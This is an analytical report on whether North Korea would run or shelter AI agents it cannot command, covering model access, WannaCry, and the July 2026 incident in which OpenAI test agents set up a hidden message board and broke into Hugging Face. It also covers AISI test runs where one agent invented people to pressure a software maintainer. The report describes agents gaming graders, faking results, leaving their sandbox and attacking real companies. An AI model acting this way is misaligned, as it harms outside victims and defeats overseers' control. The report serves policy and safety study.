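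Renting servers would make North Korea dependent on a hosting company instead of an AI company. A hosting company can shut down a server, but it may know much less than an AI company about what its customer is doing, because it does not normally read the prompts. 38 North warned in its first study of North Korean AI that rented computing could undermine export controls, which mostly cover physical goods. Governments can ask hosting companies to check their customers more carefully, but someone who lends a name to an IT worker could also lend it to rent a server.

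If North Korea owns the machines, no company can turn them off remotely, but the state has to get the chips, power them and replace those that fail. Customs officers and export controls can make all this slower and more expensive. The model's developer cannot recall a copy.

Kimsuky may already run AI models itself. Genians found local AI programs, tools for building agents and the commercial code editor Cursor on machines linked to the group, Raj reports in *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools to automate cyberattacks*. If Kimsuky does run models itself, it apparently combines them with foreign services.

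The third way is to steal a closed model's parameters, the files that a company like OpenAI or Anthropic keeps on its own servers. There is evidence of an opportunity to do this, but no evidence of a theft. 38 North describes an IT worker who interviewed at an AI company and heard from about 20 other companies the same day, all with jobs in AI development. It also reports that some workers have permission to steal their employers' intellectual property. Most such jobs would not give a new programmer access to a leading model's parameters, and many of the companies probably don't have a leading model.

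A theft of this kind would be expensive because it would occupy North Korea's best hackers. If TraderTraitor gave up all other thefts for four months, about as long as the Binance operation took, it would forgo almost $500 million at its average rate of theft up to September 2025. The true cost might be much lower, since the group can probably work on several targets at once, but stealing a model would still be worthwhile only if the free ones were considerably worse. North Korea would also need powerful computers to run the stolen model.

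| Way to get an agent | Main cost | Dependence on outsiders | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts under false names | Subscriptions and replacement accounts | High | The AI company, at any moment |
| Open-weight model, rented machines | Perhaps $18,000 a month for a large server | Moderate | The hosting company, if it identifies the customer |
| Open-weight model, owned machines | Chips, electricity and engineers | Low after purchase | Nobody quickly, though export controls can limit new chips |
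| Stolen parameters | Months of elite hackers' time, plus powerful machines | Low for the model, higher for rented machines | The AI company before the theft, and later only whoever controls the machines |

None of these has yet visibly given North Korea an agent that works alone from start to finish. In November 2026, INSS reported no confirmed case of North Korean hackers using AI to carry out an entire operation autonomously, from the break-in to obtaining the money, according to VOA's *북한 해킹조직, SI 활용 일상화…사이버 공격 고도화 우려*.

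### How far a copied model trails the best

Open-weight models are generally weaker than the best closed ones, but the gap can be small. In July 2026 the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), an advocacy group, wrote that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai performed nearly as well as the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This comparison is a newsletter's summary of general performance, and closed models have improved since.

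The gap may be wider for hacking, because an intrusion takes many steps and small differences in reliability compound. Suppose one model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, another does so 97 per cent of the time, and any error ends the attack. The first would complete 100 steps in 37 per cent of attempts and the second in 5 per cent. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, which would narrow the difference, but a model that almost matches its rivals on short tests could still be much worse at a long break-in.

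It matters more to North Korea that a copied model is good enough than that it is the best. Anthropic estimates that the Claude models of September 2025 could do most of GTG-1002's tactical work. If open-weight models trail the best models by a year or less at hacking, then as of December 2026, almost 15 months later, North Korea can download a model about as capable, although it would still have to build the program that directs the agents.

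A customer using a false name also can't always get the best closed model, as Anthropic's early limits on access to Mythos showed. North Korea has to choose between an open-weight model that it can alter freely and whichever closed model it can get an account for, which may refuse some requests and report others. That makes the open-weight model more attractive than test scores alone would suggest.

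### Why copying would usually replace sheltering

No published source describes North Korea considering whether to host a rogue agent, so what follows is inference. A rogue agent and a copied model both need chips and electricity. Instead of giving a server to an agent it does not command, North Korea could use that server to run a copied model that takes orders from the Bureau. The state would then choose the targets and keep all the money.

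Suppose a copied agent on one server earns the state $100,000 a month. A rogue agent that used the same server and handed over half its income would have to earn more than $200,000 a month to be worth more to the state. If it handed over 80 per cent, as many North Korean labourers abroad do, it would have to earn more than $125,000. In general, a rogue agent that hands over a share *s* of its income must earn more than 1/*s* times as much as the copy. It must earn still more to offset the risk that it may attack the wrong target or act against its host.

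A rogue agent could be worth that much if it ran on a far better model than any that North Korea could download. But if the agent kept its parameters on North Korean machines, the state could copy them and try to retrain the copy to follow orders. This might fail, since the copy would start with the original's tendencies and North Korea is only known to have worked with much smaller models. An agent that foresaw the attempt could keep its parameters elsewhere and use North Korea only for other services. That would make it harder to exploit, but it would also need less from the state.

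The agent might also have stolen money, working accounts or access to a company's network, none of which come with a model's parameters. These are better reasons to deal with it than its skill, but they may justify only a short arrangement, because North Korea could buy the access or take a payment without sheltering the agent permanently.

The argument depends on North Korea being able to direct its copies most of the time. It is weaker if they often ignore their instructions, because the state would then face some of the same risks with them as with a rogue agent. The chatbot Fountain of Wisdom is a small indication of how cautious the government is likely to be. It appears to sort each question before passing it to the model, and its on-screen warning makes the user alone responsible for any malicious use.

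## WannaCry, the North Korean worm of 2017

On 12 May 2017 the WannaCry worm began spreading between computers worldwide, locking files and demanding a ransom. The United States and several allies later blamed North Korea. Nobody chose the victims or steered the worm after its release, so it is the nearest precedent for a North Korean AI agent that runs without direction. The precedent is imperfect, partly because analysts disagree about whether anyone meant to release the worm when they did.

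### How it spread

A worm is a program that copies itself to other computers without anyone having to open a file. Ransomware encrypts a computer's files and demands payment for the key to unlock them. WannaCry was the first program to combine the two, according to SC Media's *NSA, British security officials*.

WannaCry entered computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had built a hacking tool to exploit the flaw, and in April 2017 an anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers posted the tool online. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it, and the fix did not initially cover old versions such as Windows XP.

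The most detailed public account is *Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018), an FBI agent's affidavit against Park Jin Hyok, the programmer whom American prosecutors charged in 2018. According to the affidavit, each newly infected computer searched its local network for others with the flaw. It also tried random internet addresses, and when one answered, it tried the addresses near it. Two earlier versions, from February to April 2017, could spread only within networks that hackers had already entered, and they reached few victims.

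The usual estimate is that WannaCry affected 300,000 computers in 150 countries, the figure given in the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns North Korean actor for WannaCry attacks* (2017). Salim Neino, a security expert, told Congress that the worm might have affected 1 million to 2 million systems in its first hours, The Washington Times (2017) reported. His figure is less certain because he extrapolated from a sample, but a count of known victims would miss people who never reported an infection.

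Britain's National Health Service was among the worst affected. The worm infected at least 37 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England, and at least 43 more suffered disruption, some because they disconnected their computers as a precaution. The NHS cancelled 6,912 appointments in a week but reported no harm to patients.

### The web address that stopped it

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who described HexagonalRodent in 2026, stopped the worm by accident. He explained how on 13 May in a post on his blog MalwareTech, *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). On the afternoon of 12 May, he ran a copy of WannaCry on a test computer and saw that it tried to contact a web address that nobody owned. He registered the address, as he had with several thousand others in the past year, because this often lets researchers count infected machines.

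WannaCry first checked this address and encrypted the computer only if it got no answer. Otherwise, it shut down. Registering the address therefore shut down every new copy that could reach it. Hutchins did not know this at first, and an employee told him that he had set off the encryption. He then ran the worm once with access to the address and once without, and it locked his files only the second time.

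Many people called the address a "kill switch", but Hutchins thought it was more likely a clumsy way to avoid researchers. Some test systems answer every request for a web address, even one that doesn't exist, so an answer would suggest that a researcher was studying the worm. Either way, anyone who registered the address could control the result of the check.

The registration did not unlock files or remove the worm from infected computers. Copies kept trying to spread, and the address had stopped about 100 million attempts by the time TechCentral interviewed Hutchins. Nobody was directing these copies or, as far as is known, making money from them.

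### The case against Park

In June 2017 the NSA linked WannaCry to the Reconnaissance General Bureau with "moderate confidence", according to the BBC's *NSA links Wannacry worm to North Korea*. Britain later called it "highly likely" that North Korea was responsible. On 19 December the United States publicly accused North Korea, and Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, said that Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan agreed, according to the White House transcript (2017). Bossert kept most of his evidence secret. Pyongyang had already dismissed such claims as "a dirty and despicable smear campaign", quoted in BetaNews' *Symantec pins WannaCry on North Korean Lazarus group*.

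The complaint against Park, which prosecutors made public in September 2018, supplied much of the missing evidence. In it, Shields connects the three versions of WannaCry to each other. Their main parts were nearly identical, and he found no sign that anyone had published the code of the earlier versions, so an outsider would have struggled to build the third. He connects the earliest version to other North Korean operations because it contained the same unusual table of data as malware used against Sony Pictures and a bank in the Philippines. Someone using a North Korean internet address had also been reading a researcher's blog about the Windows flaw.

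This is good evidence that the group behind the Sony attack wrote WannaCry. Shields ties Park to that group through email accounts connected with Chosun Expo, the front company that employed him. Park is charged with conspiracy, so prosecutors would not have to prove that he wrote any part of the worm. The Treasury sanctioned him and the company on the day the complaint became public, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged in Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyberattacks*.

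### What it earned and what it cost

By early August 2017, about 330 victims had paid a little over $140,000 in total. If the worm infected 300,000 computers, roughly one victim in 900 paid. That total is slightly more than the $120,000 a year that one IT worker is supposed to bring in.

John Demers, a senior Justice Department official, put the damage at hundreds of millions of dollars, if not billions. Bossert wrote that the attack "cost billions", as quoted in Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017). Neither published a calculation. Even $200 million in damage would be more than 1,400 times what the hackers received.

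Victims stopped paying once they heard that payment did not unlock their files. WannaCry could decrypt a computer if it received the right key, but it had no automatic way to match a payment with the victim who made it. Jake Williams, founder of the security company Rendition InfoSec, said in Threatpost's *Someone Failed to Contain WannaCry* that ransomware normally gives each victim or small group of victims a separate bitcoin address. WannaCry used only three addresses. A few victims reportedly recovered their files, but they had to contact the hackers and prove they had paid.

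### Sabotage, a money scheme or an accident

Bossert thought the hackers mainly wanted "havoc and destruction" and that the money was a side benefit. His main argument was that competent extortionists would have unlocked the computers of people who paid, so that others would pay too. The failure to unlock them shows that the scheme was badly designed, which fits a careless thief as well as a saboteur. A saboteur could also have removed the web address check and released the worm again, as Hutchins warned at the time, but the version he stopped was the last of the three described in the complaint.

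Ross Rustici, an analyst at the security company Cybereason, doubted in *Breaking the mold* that North Korea was responsible. He pointed out that the country usually aims destructive attacks at its main enemies and invents an activist group to take credit, but WannaCry did relatively little damage in South Korea, Japan and the United States, and nobody claimed it. It also drew attention away from an important North Korean missile test two days later. These are strong arguments against a planned show of force by the leadership but much weaker ones against North Korean authorship, because a crew that only wanted money would not claim credit and might know nothing about the missile test.

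Britain saw WannaCry as an attempt to get around sanctions. The NSA also thought it was meant to raise money, but considered the effort "flawed", according to CircleID's *North Korea’s Spy Agency Behind WannaCry* (2017). The earlier versions support this view, since they also demanded bitcoin. With only a few victims, the hackers could have matched payments to victims by hand, and they may have added the ability to spread without changing how they handled payments. In July and August 2017 someone sent the ransoms collected by the second and third versions to exchanges and converted them into Monero, a cryptocurrency that is harder to trace. This suggests that the hackers cared about the money, although a saboteur might have collected it too.

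Williams thought that WannaCry had escaped from a test computer. He said he was "100 percent sure" that its developers had never intended to release this version, because nobody would knowingly use such a crude off switch. A commenter signing as Vesselin Bontchev argued similarly under security expert Schneier's (2017) blog post *NSA Links WannaCry to North Korea*, saying that the program was full of bugs and that nobody had tested it.

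The timing is consistent with an escape. On 9 May a security company published code for testing the Windows flaw, and another firm found that WannaCry probably contained part of it. If so, the hackers had at most three days to add the code before the outbreak. The North Korean user was still visiting the blog on 10, 11 and 12 May, so the hackers may not have finished their work. But a hurried release would explain the same mistakes, and the hackers had a reason to hurry, because organisations were installing Microsoft's fix and leaving fewer computers to infect. No one has publicly identified a test computer from which the worm escaped, so Williams's certainty goes well beyond the evidence.

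WannaCry was most likely a badly built scheme to make money. Its release could still have been an accident, if the hackers lost control of the program before it was ready.

### Harm to Russia and China

Bossert said that people in Russia and China "took this one badly". The victims included Russia's interior ministry and central bank and a Chinese energy company. Rustici thought the two countries were the worst affected because so many people there used pirated copies of Windows. Russia and China were also North Korea's most important partners, and its internet connections ran through both. Only weeks earlier, Russia had blocked a UN statement condemning North Korean missile tests.

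The hackers could have made the worm skip Russian and Chinese internet addresses, which Rustici called a trivial change. He took their failure to do so as evidence that North Korea was not responsible. If the FBI is right that North Korea was responsible, the hackers either didn't think about the risk to the country's partners or didn't think avoiding it was worth a little extra work.

There is no public sign that the attack damaged North Korea's relations with Russia or China. A reporter at Bossert's briefing mentioned that Vladimir Putin had criticised the NSA over the attack, for keeping software flaws secret. Russia and China voted for harsher UN sanctions on North Korea later in 2017, but in response to its weapons tests. Either country may have complained privately, and outsiders would probably not know if they had.

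American retaliation was also mild. The Globe Post (2017) reported on the day of the accusation that no retaliatory measures had followed. Bossert admitted that Washington had little pressure left to apply because it was already using almost all of it against the nuclear programme. A country under such heavy sanctions has less to lose if it accidentally causes further damage.

### How much harm the regime tolerates

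Before WannaCry, the group had used another worm, Brambul, since at least 2015. Brambul emailed the hackers the passwords of computers it had broken into, and they used some of those computers in later attacks. They were therefore already willing to let a program find its own victims when this gave them something useful.

The worm's developers also had several hours to stop WannaCry. US authorities dated the first reports to about 8:00 UTC on 12 May, and Hutchins did not start investigating until about 13:30 UTC. The developers knew the web address in their program and could have registered it themselves. But if they had included it only to detect researchers, they may not have realised that registering it would stop the worm.

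North Korea kept hacking after WannaCry. Microsoft and Facebook disrupted some of its operations in December 2017, and the complaint describes attempts to rob banks into 2018. North Korea's largest known operations since then have been thefts from chosen victims. A simpler explanation than fear of worms is that such thefts bring in more money. The Bangladesh Bank theft, the year before WannaCry, had brought in more than 500 times as much as the worm did. The leadership may instead have decided that worms were too dangerous.

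WannaCry is better evidence about the hackers than about Kim Jong Un. Bossert said he was comfortable that the government had directed the attack, but partly on the grounds that everything in North Korea happens on the leadership's orders. Fortune (2017) reported that the security firm Symantec thought at first that members of the group might have been moonlighting. The hackers could also have been following a general order to earn foreign currency and chosen the method themselves. It is unknown whether anyone in Pyongyang approved the worm beforehand or punished the hackers afterwards.

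At a minimum, a North Korean crew built a program that could harm people almost anywhere, took few precautions, and caused damage without visible consequences for the state. But foreigners suffered nearly all of that damage, so the case is not evidence of how the leadership would react to a program that threatened its own money, secrets or control.

### How an agent would differ

WannaCry met part of the definition of a rogue agent because it kept running without anyone in command. But it could not form a plan or change one. It shut down whenever it reached the registered address, and could not recognize this as a mistake. An AI agent might have removed the check for that address, or looked for another flaw after Microsoft fixed the first. AI agents have already exceeded their instructions in ways their operators did not foresee.

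An agent can also choose its targets, which could reduce accidental damage if it reliably obeyed an order to avoid Russia and China. If it did not obey reliably, it could do more harm than a worm by seeking out the most valuable systems.

An AI agent can also hold money. The ransoms from WannaCry's main outbreak stayed in the wallets where victims had sent them for almost twelve weeks, until someone moved them on 3 August. Unlike the worm, an agent with the keys to those wallets could have used the $140,000 to rent servers and keep itself running.

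In one respect, an AI agent would be easier to contain than WannaCry. WannaCry was small enough to run on an ordinary office computer, so every machine it infected could keep it going. Very few of those computers could have run a large AI model. An agent could still infect ordinary machines with small programs and control them remotely, but the agent itself would have to run on powerful hardware that somebody owned and could switch off. WannaCry needed nothing from North Korea after its release, so Pyongyang never had to decide whether to keep it running.

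## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and what a state operator could lose control of

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack, and OpenAI didn't learn that its agents were involved until a week after it ended. North Korea was not involved. But the agents chose their target and changed their methods as they went, which WannaCry did not do, so they give a better idea than WannaCry of what a North Korean crew could lose control of if it used similar agents.

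### The test

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of a research model it did not intend to release. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to see the model's full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

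Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw did not lead to the flag. OpenAI says in its technical report of August 2026 that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Many agents with such a task kept looking for another way to pass. These 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

The agents should not have been able to communicate with each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of how they did. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board inside one of OpenAI's internal services.

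### From message board to attack

Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They expected the grading program to check how they had obtained the flags, so they spent days trying to fool that check instead of simply submitting the flags. OpenAI ran no such check, so METR thinks the agents could have had a perfect score immediately.

Some agents began to manage others. While it was active, one sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. It also assigned some agents to recruit others that had little time left for their own tasks and persuade them to run experiments that would probably make them fail. METR thinks the group reached milestones that no single agent of similar ability would have reached.

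On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The next day the agents broke into the company's servers. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already using the board joined in, though they acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task. By 13 July the agents had run commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI.

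Investigators disagree about the motive. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face, which reconstructed about 17,600 actions and concluded that the agents aimed to steal the test's solutions. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grading worked, since many had already decided that their task had no solution. METR's explanation has better support because its investigators had the agents' recorded reasoning. But the records were far too long for three people to read, so they relied on other AI agents, which made several mistakes. Under both explanations, the agents attacked a real company to get a better test score.

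The agents were only partly rogue. They ran on OpenAI's computers, depended on OpenAI to keep them running, and were still working on a task it had set. But OpenAI had lost control of their methods and their choice of target, and a North Korean operator could lose control of its agents in the same way.

### How OpenAI found out

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected unusual activity, and staff traced it to an earlier ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the service that hosted the board. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood that agents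 were communicating.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system but did not say whose it was. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. After another internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI then stopped the tests.

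By that time the attack was over. Many agents, including all 11 that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators, had stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July. METR does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still called the break-in the most severe activity of its kind that the company had identified from its models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but made only 27 public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After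 Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that no court has tested these claims and that the number does not mean 80 successful attacks.

### Ten runs in 122

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar problem two weeks later. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet.

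In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour started, and ended every run within an hour.

If every run has the same chance *p* of an unsanctioned action and no run affects another, the chance of at least one such action in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 10 in 122, that chance is about 99 per cent for fifty runs. But the result depends heavily on the model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other, while the remaining five models had none.

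| Assumed rate | Chance of at least one such run in 50 |
|---|---|
| 9 in 43 (Mythos 5) | over 99.9% |
| 10 in 122 (all seven models) | 99% |
| 1 in 35 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 77% |
| One-hundredth of the rate for all seven | 4% |

The last row reflects OpenAI's finding that its agents' tendency to break into computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they had the instructions and software its customers normally get. OpenAI measured a different behaviour in a different test, so the 4 per cent is only an illustration. Even at the low rate in that row, a crew running 1,000 agents would have a 56 per cent chance of at least one incident.

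AISI's runs are a poor forecast of what would happen elsewhere. They were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and reused. Failures therefore tend to cluster, so a group of fifty runs is more likely to have no failures, or several, than the formula implies. Errors in some of the prompts also led agents to conclude they could not succeed within the rules. AISI cannot yet tell how far the agents believed the real internet was part of the exercise.

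Two other test conditions would be much more familiar to a North Korean crew. AISI had left internet access open and switched off the filters against hacking, and a hacker would want both. But the crew would have a different idea of misconduct. Inventing people to deceive a programmer is close to the usual work of TraderTraitor's members. The crew would approve of much of what alarmed AISI, so the rate at which agents did something the crew did *not* want could be far below 10 in 122.

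### An attack on the wrong country

What follows is inference from these incidents and from how North Korea's operations are known to work. Suppose a crew in China rents servers in another country under a false name and orders its agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

An agent might break into a Chinese company because that company supplies software to the exchange, much as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because it might hold something useful. The crew could prevent the most obvious mistakes by blocking connections to Chinese internet addresses, but many Chinese companies keep data on servers abroad, and the agent might not recognise who owned them.

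The crew could notice such an attack if it had time to read the agent's records. OpenAI had complete records and a security department, yet it took nine days after the break-in to link its agents to Hugging Face, and it needed Hugging Face's help to confirm the link. A North Korean crew could hardly ask a Chinese company which of its passwords an intruder stole, and it might first hear about the attack from the Chinese police.

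It could then stop the agent and give up the access, but it could not undo the break-in. Rented machines would make the attack somewhat harder to see, especially if the agent moved to computers the crew had never rented. OpenAI's agents did this when they ran part of their attack from a server belonging to another company's customer.

How much this would harm North Korea depends on how China responds. China could expel North Korean IT workers or close the accounts that launderers use. WannaCry had no visible effect on relations with China, which suggests that North Korea could survive one accident, but China would find it harder to excuse an agent that repeatedly robbed or spied on Chinese companies.

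### Exposure before the theft

North Korea loses little when the FBI blames it for a successful theft, but much more if the victim discovers the operation beforehand. The Binance thieves prepared for about four months, and a single mistake by an AI agent could have exposed the operation and wasted that work.

The agents in both tests were careless in this sense. In AISI's test, an agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents. OpenAI's agents put stolen data in public datasets on Hugging Face and left enough traces for the victim to find the address of an OpenAI server. An agent working for North Korea might similarly reveal a facilitator's accounts or another crew's target, which investigators could not learn from the blockchain.

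The first sign that the agent had exposed the operation would probably be that a stolen password stopped working. But the victim might have changed its passwords as a routine precaution, and the crew could not easily tell the difference. If the crew guessed wrong, it might abandon an operation that was still secret or continue one that the police were already watching.

Secrecy would also limit the clean-up. AISI worked with GitHub, where its agent had posted, to remove what the agent had left and warn the people it had contacted. A North Korean crew could delete only what it still had the passwords for, and not other people's copies. If the crew had rented the server, the hosting company might keep a copy of everything on it and give it to investigators.

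### Stolen money that nobody can reach

An agent could lose a crew's money without trying to take it. If told to protect stolen coins from being frozen, it might move them to a new wallet and store the only key in its working files. If the server then shut down and the files were lost, the coins would still be visible on the blockchain, but nobody could spend them. The main coordinators of the Hugging Face attack were holding plans and assignments when they stopped without warning. If they had been holding the only keys to a wallet, its owner would have lost everything in it.

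This would be the easiest of the losses to notice, because an operator who doubts an agent's report about money can look up the transfer on the public ledger within minutes. Agents can send false reports. METR found faked results in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it analysed, though these came from small experiments and were meant to fool the grading program, not people.

It would also be the hardest loss to reverse. North Korea could not recover the money by asking a stablecoin issuer to freeze it, since the issuer would keep it frozen or hand it to the victim. It also could not sue, or publicly offer a reward as Bybit did. If the server were rented, anyone at the hosting company who could read its storage could copy the keys.

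The crew could limit the damage by giving each agent a small amount. Elliptic could still see about $2.35 billion of the Binance money in late November. If the launderers divided it into batches of $5 million, losing one batch would cost them 0.2 per cent of the total. Losing one batch in twelve would cost them about 8 per cent, a tolerable loss and slightly less than the thieves lost in their first days of laundering on Tron. An agent that held all the keys could lose an amount equal to the entire theft.

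### An agent that keeps running

OpenAI's experience shows how hard it can be to find everything that needs stopping. It ended the ExploitGym tests on 20 July. By 23 July its staff had reported that all work with that family of research models had stopped, but they later found one more version, which they shut down on 29 July. The company had not known about every copy in use, and nothing in its report suggests that this version had resisted or hidden.

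Responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. On 19 July, agents based on a different model had found access codes left by earlier agents and used them to regain control of the same service. Stopping an agent therefore does not remove what it leaves behind, and a later agent may use it.

A slow decision can matter as much as a missing copy. According to California's complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, on 20 September OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent was outside its test environment, but the training run continued for two hours until human reviewers stepped in. If so, the delay was about six times as long as the main part of the Binance theft.

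A North Korean crew could switch off a machine it owned. It could also delete a rented server if it still had the password and knew the server existed. Secrecy could make this harder, because if the police arrested the only person who knew which false names the crew had used to rent servers, nobody else could find all the servers. An agent with access to stolen cryptocurrency could also rent servers that no member of the crew knew about.

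The crew might notice payments from its wallets to a hosting company, or attacks that no one had ordered. But if an agent stopped reporting, the crew would have trouble telling whether it was still running. The agent would need powerful hardware, which would limit how far it could spread, and it would stop if the hosting bill went unpaid. If it paid the bill itself, North Korea would have unintentionally created a rogue agent.

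### Why the regime might keep control

The best reason to doubt all this is that North Korea could give its agents much less freedom. A crew could use them to write code, search a network or draft messages, while people choose the targets and hold the wallet keys. Microsoft found that people still directed North Korea's operations in October 2026. North Korea also puts a manager over every small team of programmers abroad, so it is unlikely to trust a program with billions of dollars.

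The circumstances of the Hugging Face attack support this objection. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and some had enough computing time to run for days. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board the longer they could work. Giving agents short tasks they can complete would remove two of the main causes.

But OpenAI had given its agents narrow tasks too. It had told each one to exploit one flaw in one program, and had meant to keep all of them off the internet. The narrow instructions did not help once the agents could reach other systems. A hacker's agent needs the internet to do its job, so a North Korean crew would start without the main barrier OpenAI relied on.

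Letting only humans hold the keys would do much more to protect the money than to prevent the crew's exposure or an attack on China. Even this protection could fail if the key holder trusted an agent's description of each transaction, as Bybit's signers trusted a web page. A North Korean launderer who has to approve thousands of transfers might check them no more carefully than those signers did.

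Close supervision also costs money and uses up some of the labour that agents save. METR estimates that its six-day investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, mostly to have AI agents read what other AI agents had done. An IT worker who meets the usual monthly quota of $10,000 would need more than three years to earn that much. Watching a few agents as they work would cost far less, but the crew would need someone skilled enough to recognise a bad decision.

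TraderTraitor has such people and little need to save labour. The ordinary crews are more likely to lose control of an agent, because they have quotas to meet and their less skilled members rely more on AI and are less able to check its work. HexagonalRodent's managers apparently monitored their teams through a list of stolen wallets. On such a list, an agent could appear to be the team's most productive member even if it had just broken into a Chinese company.

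## The hijackers North Korea has housed since 1970, and whether it would shelter an agent it cannot command

No public report describes North Korea hosting a rogue AI agent, but the country has taken in foreigners who arrived uninvited. Japanese police think three of the men who hijacked an airliner to North Korea in 1970 are still there. North Korea protected such people from their own governments, but it also decided where they lived, what they studied and whom they met. It would struggle to control a rogue agent in the same way, which is the main reason to doubt that it would shelter one.

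### A guest house near Pyongyang

On 31 March 1970, nine members of the Red Army Faction, a far-left Japanese group, hijacked a Japan Airlines plane with 129 people on board. They released the passengers in Fukuoka and Seoul, took a vice-minister of transport hostage in their place, and landed in North Korea on 3 April, according to Segye Ilbo's *요도호 납치 사건 용의자 1명 평양서 사망*. North Korea let the vice-minister and the crew go home and kept the hijackers.

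The hijackers had not told North Korea they were coming. They wanted military training and planned to return to Japan within months to start a revolution. Instead, according to Takazawa's *How Japanese Student Radicals Became Juche Believers in North Korea* (2018), the ruling party put them in a first-class hotel for four days and then in a country guest house, with a chef, an attendant and tailor-made suits. It forbade them to go out, and they did not know where the house was. When they shouted slogans on their morning run, an official suggested they stop because the neighbours might learn that Japanese people were living there. Takazawa had known the group's leader as a student activist, and he relied on memoirs the hijackers gave him.

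The party never gave the hijackers military training. Each time they asked, the party said it would consider the request, and they gradually understood that this meant no. Instead, teachers came every day to lecture on juche, Kim Il Sung's doctrine of self-reliance, and repeated the same lecture to anyone who gave the wrong answer. In May 1972 the hijackers announced at a press conference that they had adopted juche.

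Takazawa calls this brainwashing. The hijackers wrote their memoirs while living under the party's control, so their praise for North Korea is weak evidence, but they had no obvious reason to invent their confinement. The guards did not always keep them in, and Kimihiro Abe recalled sneaking out at night and skating across a frozen river to look at villages. But the group depended on the party even for towels and toothbrushes, and could not leave the country without its help.

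### What the hijackers did for North Korea

Japanese investigators say North Korea later used members of the group abroad. Jiji Press' *「よど号」赤木容疑者死亡か* reports that police want Abe, who now uses the surname Uomoto, and two of the hijackers' wives on suspicion of abducting three young Japanese. The group denies involvement, and no court has tried the three suspects because they are in North Korea.

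The best-known evidence comes from Megumi Yao, the former wife of another hijacker, who told a Tokyo court in 2002 that she had tricked a student, Keiko Arimoto, into going to North Korea. She used a job offer to do it, according to *Keiko Arimoto J0000014*, a case record by the human rights group TJWG. In July 1983 a Western intelligence service photographed Arimoto at Copenhagen airport with Kim Yu-chol, a North Korean agent who posed as a diplomat. Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *私が有本恵子さんを北朝鮮に連れて行きました* says Kim's job was to direct and watch the hijackers' group in Europe.

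Kim Jong Il, then North Korea's leader, admitted in 2002 that his country had abducted Japanese citizens, so the state's responsibility is not in serious doubt. The evidence for each hijacker's role is weaker. According to the Tokyo government's page, Yao said she handed Arimoto to Kim Yu-chol, but according to TJWG's record, she handed Arimoto to Uomoto.

Other assignments seem to have produced little. Yao opened a bar in Yokosuka to get close to students at Japan's military academy, but it closed within months. Her husband, Yasuhiro Shibata, spent three years entering and leaving Japan on forged passports and trying to recruit teenagers before police arrested him in 1988.

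Another hijacker, Yoshimi Tanaka, worked for North Korean intelligence, according to Japanese authorities cited in The Japan Times' *Red Army fugitive returned for trial* (2000). In March 1996 Cambodian police stopped a North Korean embassy car near the Vietnamese border with Tanaka inside. The Cambodia Daily reported that he claimed diplomatic immunity and stayed in the car for more than 24 hours. The Independent reported that he was with three North Korean diplomats and had $30,000 in genuine cash, and linked the trip to an alleged state operation that produced up to $10 million in fake banknotes a year.

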